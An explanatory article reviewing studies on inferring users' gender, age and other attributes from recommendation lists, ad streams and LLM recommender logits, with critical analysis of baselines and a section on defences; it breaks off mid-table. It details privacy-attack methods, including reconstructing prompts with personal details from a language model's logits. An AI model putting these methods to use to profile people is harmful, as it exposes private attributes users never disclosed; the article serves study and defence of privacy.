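A classifier that gets only lists usually treats each film as an ID with no relation to the others. It can learn from the labelled users that film 1,204 is more common on women's lists than on men's, but it learns nothing about films that were recommended to none of those users. An attacker with 480 labelled users and lists of 20 films has 9,600 recommendations to learn from, for a catalogue of about 3,700 films. Recommenders favour popular films, so a few films will account for many of these recommendations and most will hardly appear.

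The attacker can use public information about films to interpret recommendations that no labelled user received, without learning anything more about the target. Suppose *Speed* is common on men's lists and the target's list contains *Con Air*, which is on no labelled user's list. From public plot summaries alone, the attacker can see that the two films are similar and count *Con Air* as evidence that the target is a man.

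Even a film's genre helps a little in guessing a user's gender. Roy and colleagues counted each MovieLens 1M user's films in stereotypically male and female genres, and the larger count matched the user's gender for 74.5 per cent of people (including a few ties). An attacker with no labelled users could therefore guess gender from genres alone and be right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for calling everybody a man. On Yahoo Movies the advantage over that baseline is about one point. Adding the two counts to a classifier that already had the ratings raised its accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

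These figures come from ratings. Zhang and Liu tried something similar with recommendation lists, using the films' titles in place of their genres.

### Four attackers with the same lists

The main experiments use LightGCN, a simplified graph neural network, to recommend a list of 20 items to every user. All four attackers have the target's list and some labelled users, but not the target's history. They differ in what they know about the items.

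The "curious" user knows only which item is which, while the developer has the recommender's item embeddings. An outside researcher has the items' titles, and a better-equipped one also has other users' histories. Zhang and Liu describe their work as the first systematic study of inferring attributes from recommendation lists, although Slokom and colleagues had tested the curious user's attack four years earlier.

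The paper uses standard classifiers for the first two attackers, and neural networks perform best among these. For the two researchers, it uses a purpose-built, multi-step attack called RAPI.

### From a title to a guess

RAPI starts by building a substitute recommender. The attacker trains three candidates on other users' histories: matrix factorisation, a neural version of it called NeuMF, and a graph neural network called NGCF. The attacker then keeps the candidate whose lists for those users overlap most with the real ones. On MovieLens 1M, matrix factorisation had the highest overlap, 0.62, so it reproduced about 12 of the 20 films that LightGCN recommended. With lists of 50 films, the overlap was 0.69. The results for Last.fm were almost the same.

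The attacker wants the substitute mainly for its item embeddings, which a model's owner can read directly. A large overlap between the substitute's lists and the real recommender's doesn't guarantee that their embeddings are similar. The lists may overlap because both recommenders favour popular films, and Zhang and Liu don't report how much a list of the most popular films would overlap with LightGCN's lists.

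The substitute has no embedding for items missing from the histories it was trained on. For these items, the attack uses BERT to turn the title into 768 numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar numbers, but a title can be misleading. For example, *The Rock* is an action film, but its title could suggest geology.

Beková and Alves provide a rough measure of how much a title reveals about an item's content. They used six language models to turn plot summaries and titles into vectors, then ranked 5,000 film titles by how close they were to each plot. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the correct title's rank, so it is 1 if the correct title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Depending on the language model, the score was between 0.69 and 0.88 for films, but only 0.34 to 0.59 for books. Film titles are therefore a fairly good guide to content, perhaps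 partly because plot summaries often contain names that are also in the title. The score does not measure how well a title indicates who watches the film.

The title's 768 numbers can't be compared directly with the substitute's embeddings, which have 64 numbers with different meanings. RAPI therefore learns a translation,

ê = W c + b,

where c is the title's vector, W is a table of 64 × 768 numbers, b contains 64 more, and ê is an estimate of the embedding that the substitute would have given the item. The attacker fits W and b on items that have both kinds of vector, then applies them to the rest.

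Zhang and Liu report that the translated vectors were about 4 units away from the substitute's own embeddings for films and about 30 units away for songs. They conclude that the film embeddings contain more information about content. The distances are weak evidence for this, because they also depend on how large the numbers in the embeddings are, which can differ between datasets. The conclusion may still be right, since it is often hard to tell much about a song's music from its title.

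Once every item has a vector in the same space, the attacker can lengthen the target's list. The program computes each remaining item's average distance from the 20 recommended ones and adds the closest, until the list has 50 items. (The distance formula printed in the paper leaves out the squares. Taken literally, it would rank the additional items in the same order for everybody, but the text calls it Euclidean distance, so this is probably a misprint.)

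The last step combines the 50 vectors into a weighted sum and passes it to a small neural network, which predicts the attribute. Training sets the weights so that more informative items count for more. If *Top Gun* separates men from women better than *Toy Story* does, it should get a larger weight. Learned weights worked better than equal weights or weights that fell steadily from the top of the list to the bottom.

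Zhang and Liu think this result confirms that items in different positions reveal different amounts of information. Their formula doesn't support this, because an item's weight depends only on its vector. *Top Gun* gets the same weight relative to the other films whether it is first or twentieth.

### How much the attackers recovered

The table shows each attacker's best accuracy. The constant guess for Last.fm comes from the similar sample that Slokom and colleagues used.

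| Dataset and attribute | Constant guess | List alone | Recommender's embeddings | Item titles | Titles and other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, gender | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| MovieLens 1M, age (7 groups) | about 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.465 |
| MovieLens 1M, occupation (21) | about 0.13 | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Last.fm, gender | about 0.58 | 0.568 | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.648 |
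| Book-Crossing, age (7 groups) | not reported | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| Cold-Rec, gender | probably 0.725 | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.676 |

On MovieLens 1M, the attacker with the list alone did no better on any attribute than guessing the same answer for everyone. Adding titles raised gender accuracy to 0.739, but that is 13 more correct guesses than the constant guess in a test group of about 600 people, which could be chance. The gains on age and occupation are more convincing. With titles, the attacker beat the constant guess by about 6 points on age and 4 on occupation, and adding other users' histories increased these margins to about 11 and 9 points. Even then, accuracy on occupation was only 0.214.

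The number of labelled users mattered most for the attributes with many values. With titles and a tenth of users labelled, accuracy on occupation was 0.126, the same as the constant guess, and it rose to 0.167 with nine tenths labelled. Accuracy on gender rose by less than half a point over the same range. This makes sense because an attacker with a tenth of the users labelled has hundreds of examples of men but only about two dozen for an average occupation. The attacker can use knowledge about films to link *Con Air* to *Speed*, but still needs enough labelled lawyers to learn what lawyers watch.

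An attacker needs far fewer histories than labels. When a tenth of users released their histories, accuracy on gender was 0.759, compared with 0.764 when nine tenths did. Zhang and Liu suggest that even a small share of the histories covers most of the catalogue.

Accuracy may understate how much the list alone reveals about gender. The paper also reports F1 scores for gender on MovieLens 1M of 0.64 for the list alone, 0.65 with titles and 0.67 with titles and histories, but doesn't state how they were averaged over men and women. If they are macro-F1 scores, guessing gets at most 0.50, so the list alone is clearly informative. This would agree with the 0.62 to 0.64 that Slokom's thesis found with shorter lists from the same dataset. If they are weighted F1 scores, guessing can reach 0.61, so the list alone is only slightly better than guessing.

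The F1 score for the list alone rose by only 0.001 as the share of labelled users grew from 10% to 90%, even though accuracy rose by 3 points. Nine times as many examples would normally make more difference, which is a reason for caution.

### The other three datasets

The Last.fm results are too uncertain to show much, because they come from only 84 people, a tenth of the 844 users. The best score of 0.648 could be off by 10 points in either direction, and that range includes the score from always guessing the same answer.

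Book-Crossing, a collection of book ratings, has about 276,000 users, so small differences in accuracy are unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on age rose from 0.180 to 0.217 when the attack used book titles. But the average user has rated only four books, so the recommender had little data about each user. Without the size of the largest age group, it is also unclear whether any of the attacks did better than always guessing that group.

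Cold-Rec, a dataset of news, videos and advertisements from services run by the Chinese company Tencent, comes from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer from Sequential Behaviors for User Modeling and Recommendation* (2020). The paper introduced PeterRec, a system that predicts facts about users from what they have watched. PeterRec predicted gender correctly for 90.6 per cent of users, while always guessing the more common gender would have been correct for 72.5 per cent. The best result from recommendation lists, 67.6 per cent, is lower than both.

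The comparison with 90.6 per cent shows how much more a viewing history can reveal than a recommendation list. PeterRec learned from up to 100 recent views per person, with gender labels for about a million users. The comparison with 72.5 per cent is less certain. Zhang and Liu's data has the same number of users, so it probably has the same share of each gender, but their decision tree scored only 0.51 with the list alone. Random guessing in proportion to the original shares would score 0.60. They may have used a sample with roughly equal numbers of men and women, in which case 0.676 would indicate a real leak.

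### Where the improvement came from

Both the attacker's knowledge and the attack itself change from one attacker to the next, so the rising scores don't isolate the value of each piece of knowledge, although Zhang and Liu interpret them that way. The curious user has a standard classifier and 20 item numbers, while the researcher with titles has text vectors, a list of 50 items and a classifier that learns weights. The paper doesn't report results for an attacker who gets only one of these three.

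The developer's results suggest that the method matters a lot. The developer has the real recommender's embeddings, while the better-equipped researcher has embeddings from an imitation, yet the developer scored 3 points lower on gender and 9 lower on age. An imitation is unlikely to be a better guide to the recommender than the original, so most of the researcher's advantage probably comes from the longer lists, the learned weights or the choice of classifier. On Cold-Rec, changing only the developer's classifier from an ordinary neural network to PeterRec raised the accuracy from 0.595 to 0.666.

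It is also unclear what data the attacker with titles had. This attacker is supposed to have no histories, and the results tables give the share of released histories as zero. But the paper's formula for this attack uses a list lengthened by the substitute recommender, which the attacker needs histories to train. Translating titles into embeddings also requires the substitute.

The attacker could get around this by comparing the titles' BERT vectors with one another to lengthen the list, which requires no translation. Another way is to train the substitute on labelled users' recommendation lists, treating the recommended films as if people had watched them. The paper describes neither method. If the experiment did use histories, the scores in the "item titles" column are for a stronger attacker than the one it was supposed to test.

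The experiments therefore show that an attacker who knows more about the items and uses a better method can infer age and occupation noticeably better than from item numbers alone, but not how much of the improvement is due to the titles. A direct test would keep the 20 films and the classifier fixed and replace only the film numbers with text vectors. It could also use plot summaries, which are as public as titles and more informative. Zhang and Liu found that a newer text model, gte-base, worked better than BERT, which suggests the quality of the text vectors makes some difference.

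### Gender from five or ten films

Hayder learns from a knowledge graph to place films in a common space without using their titles. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Anna, rated, *Speed*) or (Anna, hasGender, woman). If the triple for Anna's gender is missing, the attack tries to fill it in.

The attack uses a model that Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) developed in *RotatE* for completing such graphs. It represents every person, film and gender by a list of complex numbers. A complex number is a point in a plane, with a distance from the centre and an angle. Each relation is a list of rotations, one for each number. The model should place Anna so that the "hasGender" rotations turn her numbers into those for "woman".

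Suppose a model uses only one number per entity, and every entity is at distance 1 from the centre. Anna is at an angle of 20 degrees, and "hasGender" is a rotation by 90 degrees, which takes her to 110. If "woman" is at 115 degrees and "man" at 250, Anna ends up 0.09 from "woman" and 1.88 from "man", so the attacker guesses that she is a woman. A real model adds up such distances over many numbers, and Hayder's attack uses 70.

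The general formula for the distance is

d = ‖h ∘ r − t‖,

where h is the first entity, r the relation, t the second entity, and ∘ means multiplying the lists number by number. Training takes a true triple and creates false ones by replacing one of the entities, for example (Anna, rated, *Sense and Sensibility*) if she never rated that film. It then adjusts all the numbers to lower

−ln σ(γ − d(true)) − average of ln σ(d(false) − γ),

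where σ is the logistic function and γ is a fixed margin. The result is small when the true triple has a distance well below γ and the false ones have distances well above it.

The films on Anna's list affect the guess by shifting her position. A rotation takes each point to exactly one other point, so no position for Anna can match five different films perfectly, and the model gives her one that fits them all reasonably well. People with similar lists therefore end up close together. Those whose genders are in the graph determine which gender the model guesses for the others nearby.

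Hayder hid the gender of a tenth of the users and used the model to predict it from 5 or 10 recommended films. As a control, Hayder ran the same attack on lists of randomly chosen films. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over five random choices of users.

| Dataset | Always "man" | 5 recommended films | 5 random films | 10 recommended films | 10 random films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
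| Yahoo Movies | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The paper compares these results with a coin toss, which is right half of the time, and concludes that the attack works well. But the attack is no more accurate than guessing the same answer for every user.

The random lists still provide evidence that the real ones contain information about gender. If the model had labelled every user a man, it would have been right for 71 per cent of them whichever films were listed. With random films, it was right for only about 52 per cent. The model therefore makes little use of the male majority, and something in the recommended films must account for the rise to 70 per cent.

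With 71 per cent of users being men, a model that has no information will be right 52 per cent of the time if it calls about 55 per cent of people men. If it calls the same share men when it has five real recommendations, an accuracy of 70 per cent means that it correctly identifies about 76 per cent of the women and 67 per cent of the men, whereas guessing that every user is a man would identify none of the women.

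This assumes that the model labels about the same share of users as men with real lists as with random ones, and Hayder doesn't report that share. The share could differ because many random films are obscure, while recommended films tend to be popular, and men supplied most of the ratings that made them popular. The model might label nearly everybody a man when given popular films. It would then score about 0.71 with real lists and about 0.5 with random ones, without telling any two users apart.

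Separate scores for men and women would settle the question, as would replacing each user's list with another user's real list. Without either, the best support is that Edizel and colleagues and Slokom's thesis both found information about gender in lists from MovieLens 1M, using measures that don't reward guessing that everyone is a man. Hayder's results are probably at least partly due to the same kind of leak.

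It is less clear how the information got into the lists. The recommender is also a RotatE model, and its knowledge graph includes demographic facts about users. Hayder removed the test users' genders from the attack model's training data, but doesn't say whether the recommender was trained on them. If so, this was an attribute-trained recommender, and its lists could reveal more about gender than the users' histories do.

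### What longer lists add

Lengthening Hayder's lists from 5 to 10 films raised the attack's accuracy by 1 point on Yahoo Movies and 8 points on MovieLens 100K. The 8-point gain is unreliable because each MovieLens test group had only about 94 people and scores varied by 3 to 4 points between groups. Yahoo's test groups had about 700 people and scores varied by 1 to 2 points, so the 1-point gain there may also be due to chance.

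On MovieLens 1M, longer lists also improved gender inference only slightly in Slokom's thesis and the experiment by Edizel and colleagues. On this evidence, the first five or ten recommendations reveal most of what a list of films can reveal about gender, so an attacker who wants to know more would do better to learn about the films than to wait for a longer list.

Zhang and Liu always started with 20 real recommendations and varied how many similar items they added. Increasing the total from 50 to 120 items raised the accuracy of inferring gender from 0.7529 to 0.7559 on MovieLens 1M, a difference of about two people in the test group. On Last.fm the gain was 0.2 percentage points, or less than one person. Zhang and Liu conclude that the length of the original list has little influence, but they never varied it. They also don't report a result for the 20 films alone, so it is unknown whether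 lengthening the list to 50 helped.

The order of the recommendations may not matter to either attack. Hayder suggests that it does, because showing the attacker the same ten films in random order lowered the accuracy on MovieLens 100K from 0.71 to 0.65. But that drop is about six people out of 94, and on Yahoo Movies shuffling lowered the accuracy by only 1 point. Triples also don't record which film came first, and the paper doesn't mention adding that information.

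## Language models that read ads, and language models that recommend

The classifiers in the earlier experiments had to learn from labelled users how men's and women's lists differ. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about who likes what, so an attacker can ask it for a guess without any labelled users. Chen and colleagues tried this on the advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australians.

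### How ads differ from recommendations

An ad stream resembles a recommendation list because in both cases a company's software picks a few items from a huge stock for one person, partly based on what that person did before. But advertisers can also choose their audience by gender or age, so an ad can reveal things about a user that the user's history doesn't.

In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by political beliefs, health causes, sexual orientation or religious practices. But Chen and colleagues cite audits showing that different groups still get different ads even when the advertiser has chosen a neutral audience, because the platform shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond.

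Ad platforms also hold auctions, in which an advertiser's bid affects who sees the ad. An ad may therefore appear because its advertiser had money to spend that week, which is weak evidence about the person who sees it.

The text and pictures of an ad can reveal far more about a user than a film title can. One ad in the Australian data, headed "ACT Rebate Finder", was aimed at homeowners interested in solar energy. ACT is the Australian Capital Territory, so the person who saw the ad probably lives in or near Canberra and may well own a house.

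### Interests from seventeen ads

In *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012), Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran tried to reconstruct the interest profiles Google used to choose ads. These profiles consisted of categories such as "Travel" and its subcategory "Car Rental & Taxi Services". Forty volunteers supplied two days of browsing history. For each volunteer, the researchers repeatedly visited 30 sites from that history so that Google would build a profile, then collected the ads shown on 15 unrelated sites. They removed ads that matched the topic of the page and ads that Google showed regardless of profile. About 30 per cent of the ads remained, or 17 per volunteer, and the researchers sorted these into Google's categories.

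For broad categories such as "Travel", 79 per cent of Castelluccia and colleagues' guesses were right, and they found 58 per cent of the categories in the profile. When they guessed from the 15 sites without the ads, those figures were only 14 and 9 per cent. Ads that someone sees at work can therefore reveal what that person reads at home. For exact categories, the figures with the ads were only 13 and 12 per cent. The average profile had between six and seven broad categories, and the researchers don't report how well an attacker would do by guessing the most common ones for everybody.

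The attack recovered interests, not gender or age. But the researchers pointed out that any personalised content, including recommendations, can leak information in this way.

### From ads to a profile in three stages

The ads came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. After filtering, there were 435,314 ads from 2021 to 2023, or about 490 per person. The attacker was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google that can also read images. It worked in three stages:

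1. The model looks at each ad and writes a caption, labels for its tone and product category, and a list of the brands, products and places in it.
2. The model reads the descriptions of all the ads from one session, guesses six attributes of the user and explains its reasoning. A new session starts when more than 389 seconds pass between two ads. The average session has seven ads.
3. The model reads its explanations for all of the user's sessions, about 72 on average, and makes a final guess.

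Human reviewers accepted 99 of 100 captions from the first stage. Splitting the work into stages keeps it cheap but can lose information. The model no longer has the ads in the last stage, so it can't use a clue it left out of its earlier explanations.

### What two years of ads revealed

The table shows the results after the third stage. The census baseline always predicts the most common value among Australians, according to census and election data. The constant guess is based instead on the published make-up of the sample. In the last version of the attack, the prompt also included background on Australia.

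| Attribute | Census baseline | Constant guess | Attack | Attack with background | Macro-F1, best guess | Macro-F1, attack with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Age (7 groups) | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Education (3 levels) | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
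| Employment (3 types) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Party preference (5 options) | 3.1% | 37.2% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The ads clearly revealed gender and age. The attack beat the constant guess on gender by 11 to 13 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 3, and guessed age correctly twice as often. Its age guesses were off by 0.85 of an age group on average, compared with 1.6 for always guessing the middle group. These are also the two attributes that Facebook collects at registration and that advertisers can target, so the result doesn't show that a list based only on someone's history would reveal as much.

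The evidence for the other attributes is much weaker. Chen and colleagues write that the F1 score for education nearly triples the baseline, but that baseline is the constant guess from the census, which gets a macro-F1 of 0.12. The proportional guess would get 0.33, almost the same as the attack's score. For party preference and employment, the attack seems to have found a weak signal. For income, it did worse than guessing on both measures, although its errors were slightly smaller than those from always naming the middle bracket (2.7 brackets instead of 3.1).

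UNSW Media's announcement, *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), lists political preferences, education level and employment status as its first examples of what ads can reveal, but the study found much less about these three than about gender and age.

The census baseline is so weak because the volunteers were unrepresentative of Australians. Most of them were men, although most Australians are women. The baseline also predicts that everyone prefers the Liberal–National Coalition, which was right for only 3 per cent of the volunteers, while 35 per cent preferred the Greens. Predicting Labor every time, without using the ads, would beat this baseline by 34 points.

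National statistics are a fair measure of what an attacker without labelled users could have guessed before seeing any ads, because that attacker wouldn't know the make-up of the sample. But the constant guess for the sample is the better test of whether the ads contain information.

The volunteers were also self-selected desktop users, and of those who reported their education level, 78 per cent had a degree. It is hard to tell whether the attack would work better or worse on a more typical group.

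Chen and colleagues also ran a "random control", which only changed the order in which the model received a user's material. Each user kept their own ads, so the comparison doesn't test for a leak. Accuracy fell by 4 points on gender and 3 on age, which suggests that order matters a little.

### One session, and human judges

Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to follow someone for long. They scored the model's guesses after each single session. They also asked six people to judge 100 of the sessions, and gave the same sessions to newer models. The people saw the ads' images, while the models read the descriptions from the first stage. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with four levels of education and five types of employment. The figures for the constant guess are approximate because they are based on shares of users, not sessions.

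| Attribute | Constant guess | Gemini 2.0 Flash, all 63,864 sessions | People, 100 sessions | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100 sessions | GPT-5, 100 sessions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64 | 59 | 74 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| Age | 21 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 31 | 30 |
| Income | 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Education | 42 | 43 | 34 | 47 | 46 | 51 |
| Employment | 42 | 48 | 38 | 51 | 51 | 53 |
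| Party preference | 37 | 35 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 31 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred little about users from one session. Over all sessions, its macro-F1 for gender was 0.59, which is better than guessing. For age, employment and party, it was within about a point of what guessing can achieve, and for income and education it was lower. Most of what the model inferred came from combining many sessions.

GPT-5, however, inferred gender correctly in 76 of the 100 sessions, about as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash did from a user's whole ad history. This supports the claim that observing a user briefly can be enough, at least for gender. With 100 sessions, the figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Both of the newer models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

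The language models also matched or beat the human judges on most attributes, but on everything except gender, the judges' macro-F1 was at most about one point better than guessing. People evidently can't tell much about a stranger's education or politics from seven ads, so a model can outperform them and still predict these attributes poorly.

The human judges needed about two hours for the 100 sessions, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. Gemini 2.0 Flash took 138 seconds and cost 18 cents, making it 52 times faster and 223 times cheaper. But it was 14 points less accurate than people on gender, and Chen and colleagues give no costs for the newer models that matched the human judges. The absolute cost matters more than the ratio, and at 18 cents per 100 sessions, the first two stages for all 891 people would cost about $114. The attacker also doesn't have to pay to collect labelled users,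 although getting the target's ads is still an obstacle.

### Films and songs without labelled users

A language model can also guess gender from the films a person has watched. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to make recommendations fairer on services that don't know their users' gender. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small public model, a user's list of films and asked it to guess the user's gender. They repeated this with several invented personas, such as people of different ages and professions, and took a majority vote.

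On MovieLens 1M, a single persona identified gender correctly for 71.9 per cent of users, about the same as calling everyone a man. The majority vote was right for 76.4 per cent, slightly better than the 74.5 per cent that Roy and colleagues got by counting films in stereotypically male and female genres. The model's explanations rely on similar stereotypes. In one example, it inferred from Disney classics, romances and a lack of action films that a user was a woman.

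Accuracy understates this result. Xin, Sun and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.835 for the vote, which seems to be the score for men, because their random guesser's F1 fits that reading. If so, the vote correctly identified about 83 per cent of the men and 59 per cent of the women, for a macro-F1 of 0.71. That is a clear signal from a model that received no labelled users. (MovieLens is public, so the model might have seen parts of it in training.)

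The vote was less accurate on Last.fm, where the model had to infer users' gender from the artists they played. It was right for 71.5 per cent of users. The random guesser's score implies that about 73 per cent of the sample were men, so always guessing "man" would have been slightly more accurate.

Both tests used people's histories, not recommendation lists. A recommendation list also contains titles, so an attacker could use the same prompt on it, though probably with less success. Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) also used music that people had chosen themselves. In *From Beats to Breaches*, they inferred age, gender, country and habits such as smoking from public playlists, but trained their classifiers on labelled users.

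Whether a language model can replace labelled users depends on how much meaning the data carries. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports a test on people's chatbot conversations, with everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves removed. Without labelled users, Llama-3.3-70B reached a weighted F1 of 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for a conventional classifier. What people write contains many more clues to where they live than a bare list of film titles does.

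### Recommenders with personal details in the prompt

Some recommenders are language models. A conventional recommender stores what it has learned about a user in an embedding, but a language model can receive that information as text each time it makes a recommendation. The user might type only "Recommend me a movie", and the service might add, for example, that the user is a 34-year-old woman who liked *Speed* and disliked *Titanic*.

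This creates another place from which personal information can leak. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* distinguishes attacks that find out whether someone's data was in the training set from attacks that find out whether it is in the prompt. He, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks of the second kind in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* and concluded that the threat is realistic. Such an attack doesn't reveal the person's gender or age.

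Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, went further and reconstructed the prompt itself. Their attack works backwards from the model's logits rather than from the recommendation that a user sees. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logits determine how likely each one is to come next.

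To get training examples for the attack, Wang and colleagues built 1.5 million artificial film prompts from public ratings, each with an age, a gender and some film titles. They ran these prompts through the target recommender, recorded the logits and trained a second, smaller language model to reconstruct the prompts from the logits. This second model generates five candidate prompts from the logits of a real user's prompt. The attacker runs each candidate through the recommender and keeps the one whose logits are most similar to those from the user's prompt.

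They tested two recommenders, TallRec and CoLLM. TallRec answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a user will like an item. CoLLM also receives embeddings from a conventional recommender.

| Recommender | Items | Titles recovered | Age and gender both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallRec | films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec | books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM | films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM | books | 26% | 28% |

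These scores are far higher than those of any attack on lists, but this attack recovers details written in the prompt rather than inferring gender from taste. The book ratings came from Amazon reviews, which don't include the reviewers' age or gender, and the researchers' procedure fills such gaps with random values. If they made the test prompts this way too, the ages and genders had no connection with the books, and the attack could recover them only because they were in the prompt. A blind guess would then get both right about 1 per cent of the time. The attack can't reveal the age of someone who never told the service, but it can still recover their history.

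The attack depends heavily on suitable training examples. A version trained on general prompts recovered almost no titles and never got a user's age and gender right. The attack also works better on titles that appeared in its training prompts, which included 96 per cent of the film titles in the test and 83 per cent of the book titles. It almost never recovered very long book titles, and it became less accurate as prompts grew from 3 titles to 11.

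The quality of the recommendations, by contrast, hardly affected the attack. When Wang and colleagues deliberately spoiled TallRec's training data, its recommendations got clearly worse, but the attack still recovered age and gender in 83 per cent of cases. Even a bad language-model recommender processes the whole prompt and leaves traces of it in its logits.

### Why logits reveal more than a list

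Suppose TallRec answers "yes" for both a 25-year-old woman and a 52-year-old man. The answers alone don't distinguish the two users, but the probability of "yes" may be 0.81 for one and 0.79 for the other, and the tiny probabilities of thousands of other words will differ too. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, while identifying one of 48 ages and one of two genders takes 6.6 bits. The model computes its answer from the logits, so by the data processing inequality the answer can't contain more information about the prompt than the logits do.

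*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Wang and colleagues built on, and showed how long such traces last. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's predictions for later words. The most likely next words soon became nearly the same as before, but the probabilities of unlikely words still differed many words later. Morris and colleagues then tried to reconstruct prompts for the chat version of Llama 2. They recovered 23 per cent of the prompts exactly when they used the probabilities of all possible next words, and none when they used only the text of a single answer.

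Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, explain why even part of the probabilities can be enough. A language model first condenses everything it has read into a hidden vector h of a few thousand numbers, and then computes the logits as

ℓ = W h,

where W is a fixed table with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The tens of thousands of logits therefore contain no more information than h, and an attacker can usually recover h, up to a fixed linear transformation, from about as many probabilities as h has numbers. By doing this for many successive words of an answer, Nazir and colleagues raised the share of exactly recovered prompts to 51 per cent.

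Enough text from a model can also reveal its prompt. In the same comparison, an attack that used only the model's written output recovered 21 per cent of the prompts exactly. A recommender that explains each choice of film in a paragraph may therefore reveal more than one that shows only titles.

Logits are much harder to get than a recommendation list, because a service has no reason to show them to users. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could intercept them between the language model and the rest of the recommender. Their attacker must also be able to send invented prompts to the recommender and read the resulting logits. Some language model providers do let customers see or work out logits, but an ordinary user of a film service can't do either.

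Wang and colleagues did not test whether the recommendations on a user's screen reveal the age and gender in the prompt. The recommendations could reveal both, as with any other recommender trained on user attributes, but an attacker would have to infer them from the films.

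## Ways to make lists reveal less

A recommendation list reveals nothing about a user's gender if men and women are equally likely to get it. In 2018 Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues proposed a requirement of this kind, called recommendation independence. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes it as unconditional statistical independence between a recommender's output and a chosen piece of information. If the requirement is met, an attacker who sees only the output can't do better than guessing that information, whatever classifier they use.

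Kamishima and colleagues stated the requirement in terms of predicted ratings, and their method tries to give men and women the same overall distribution of them. Matching these distributions isn't enough to keep lists from revealing gender, because a recommender could predict the same mix of high and low ratings for both groups and still put action films at the top for men and romances at the top for women.

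*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) applies the idea to the list itself. It argues that making each user's embedding independent of the attribute is sufficient, because the recommender computes the user's scores from the embedding. This is nearly right, but most recommenders also leave out items the user has already seen, which uses the user's history directly. This filtering probably explains why even lists of the most popular films revealed a little about age in Slokom's thesis.

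### What independence costs

Suppose a service has 280 women and 720 men and can show each of them either a romance or an action film. Sixty per cent of the women (168 people) and 20 per cent of the men (144 people) prefer romance. An ordinary recommender shows everybody the kind of film they prefer, so being shown a romance is a strong clue that the user is a woman.

If recommendations must be independent of gender, the same share of women and men must get the romance. If the service knows everyone's gender, it disappoints the fewest users by setting that share at 20 per cent. All the men still get their favourite, but 112 women who wanted a romance get an action film. A share of 60 per cent would instead disappoint 288 men, so the women lose out because there are fewer of them.

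Making recommendations independent of gender disappoints even more people if the service doesn't know users' gender, because it can then treat people differently only according to their taste. If it shows the romance to a share *a* of romance fans and a share *b* of everybody else, the shares of women and men who see it are 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*, which are equal only if *a* = *b*. The service must therefore ignore taste, and the best it can do is show everybody the action film, which disappoints 312 people.

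This solution hides a person's gender only from an attacker who sees nothing but the list. It recommends a romance to every man who likes romances, so an attacker who knows from someone's history that they like romances and sees an action film on their list can be certain that the person is a woman.

Real recommenders choose among thousands of films, many of which appeal to men and women about equally, so they should lose less accuracy than in this example. Services can also settle for partial independence. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes how to add an independence term to the training objective, with a parameter η that sets how much accuracy to give up for independence.

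### Adding films to the history

Weinsberg and colleagues designed the earliest defence, BlurMe, which adds ratings to a user's history before the recommender gets it, to hide the user's gender. BlurMe uses logistic regression to rank films by how strongly they indicate each gender, then adds ratings for the films most typical of the opposite gender. They report that this has an insignificant effect on the recommendations.

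Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, pointed out a problem with adding films to disguise a user's gender: a man may not want *Gone with the Wind* in his history, and the disguise becomes obvious if every man has it. Their method, PerBlur, starts from the 50 films most typical of the opposite gender and adds those that people with similar taste have rated most often. It stops adding a film to histories once the number of people who have it has doubled. An optional second step removes the films most typical of the user's own gender.

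Both methods were tested on MovieLens 1M with a classifier that infers gender from a user's history. The table shows the classifier's AUC. The average user has 166 films, so adding 5 per cent means adding about eight.

| Films added | BlurMe | PerBlur | PerBlur with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
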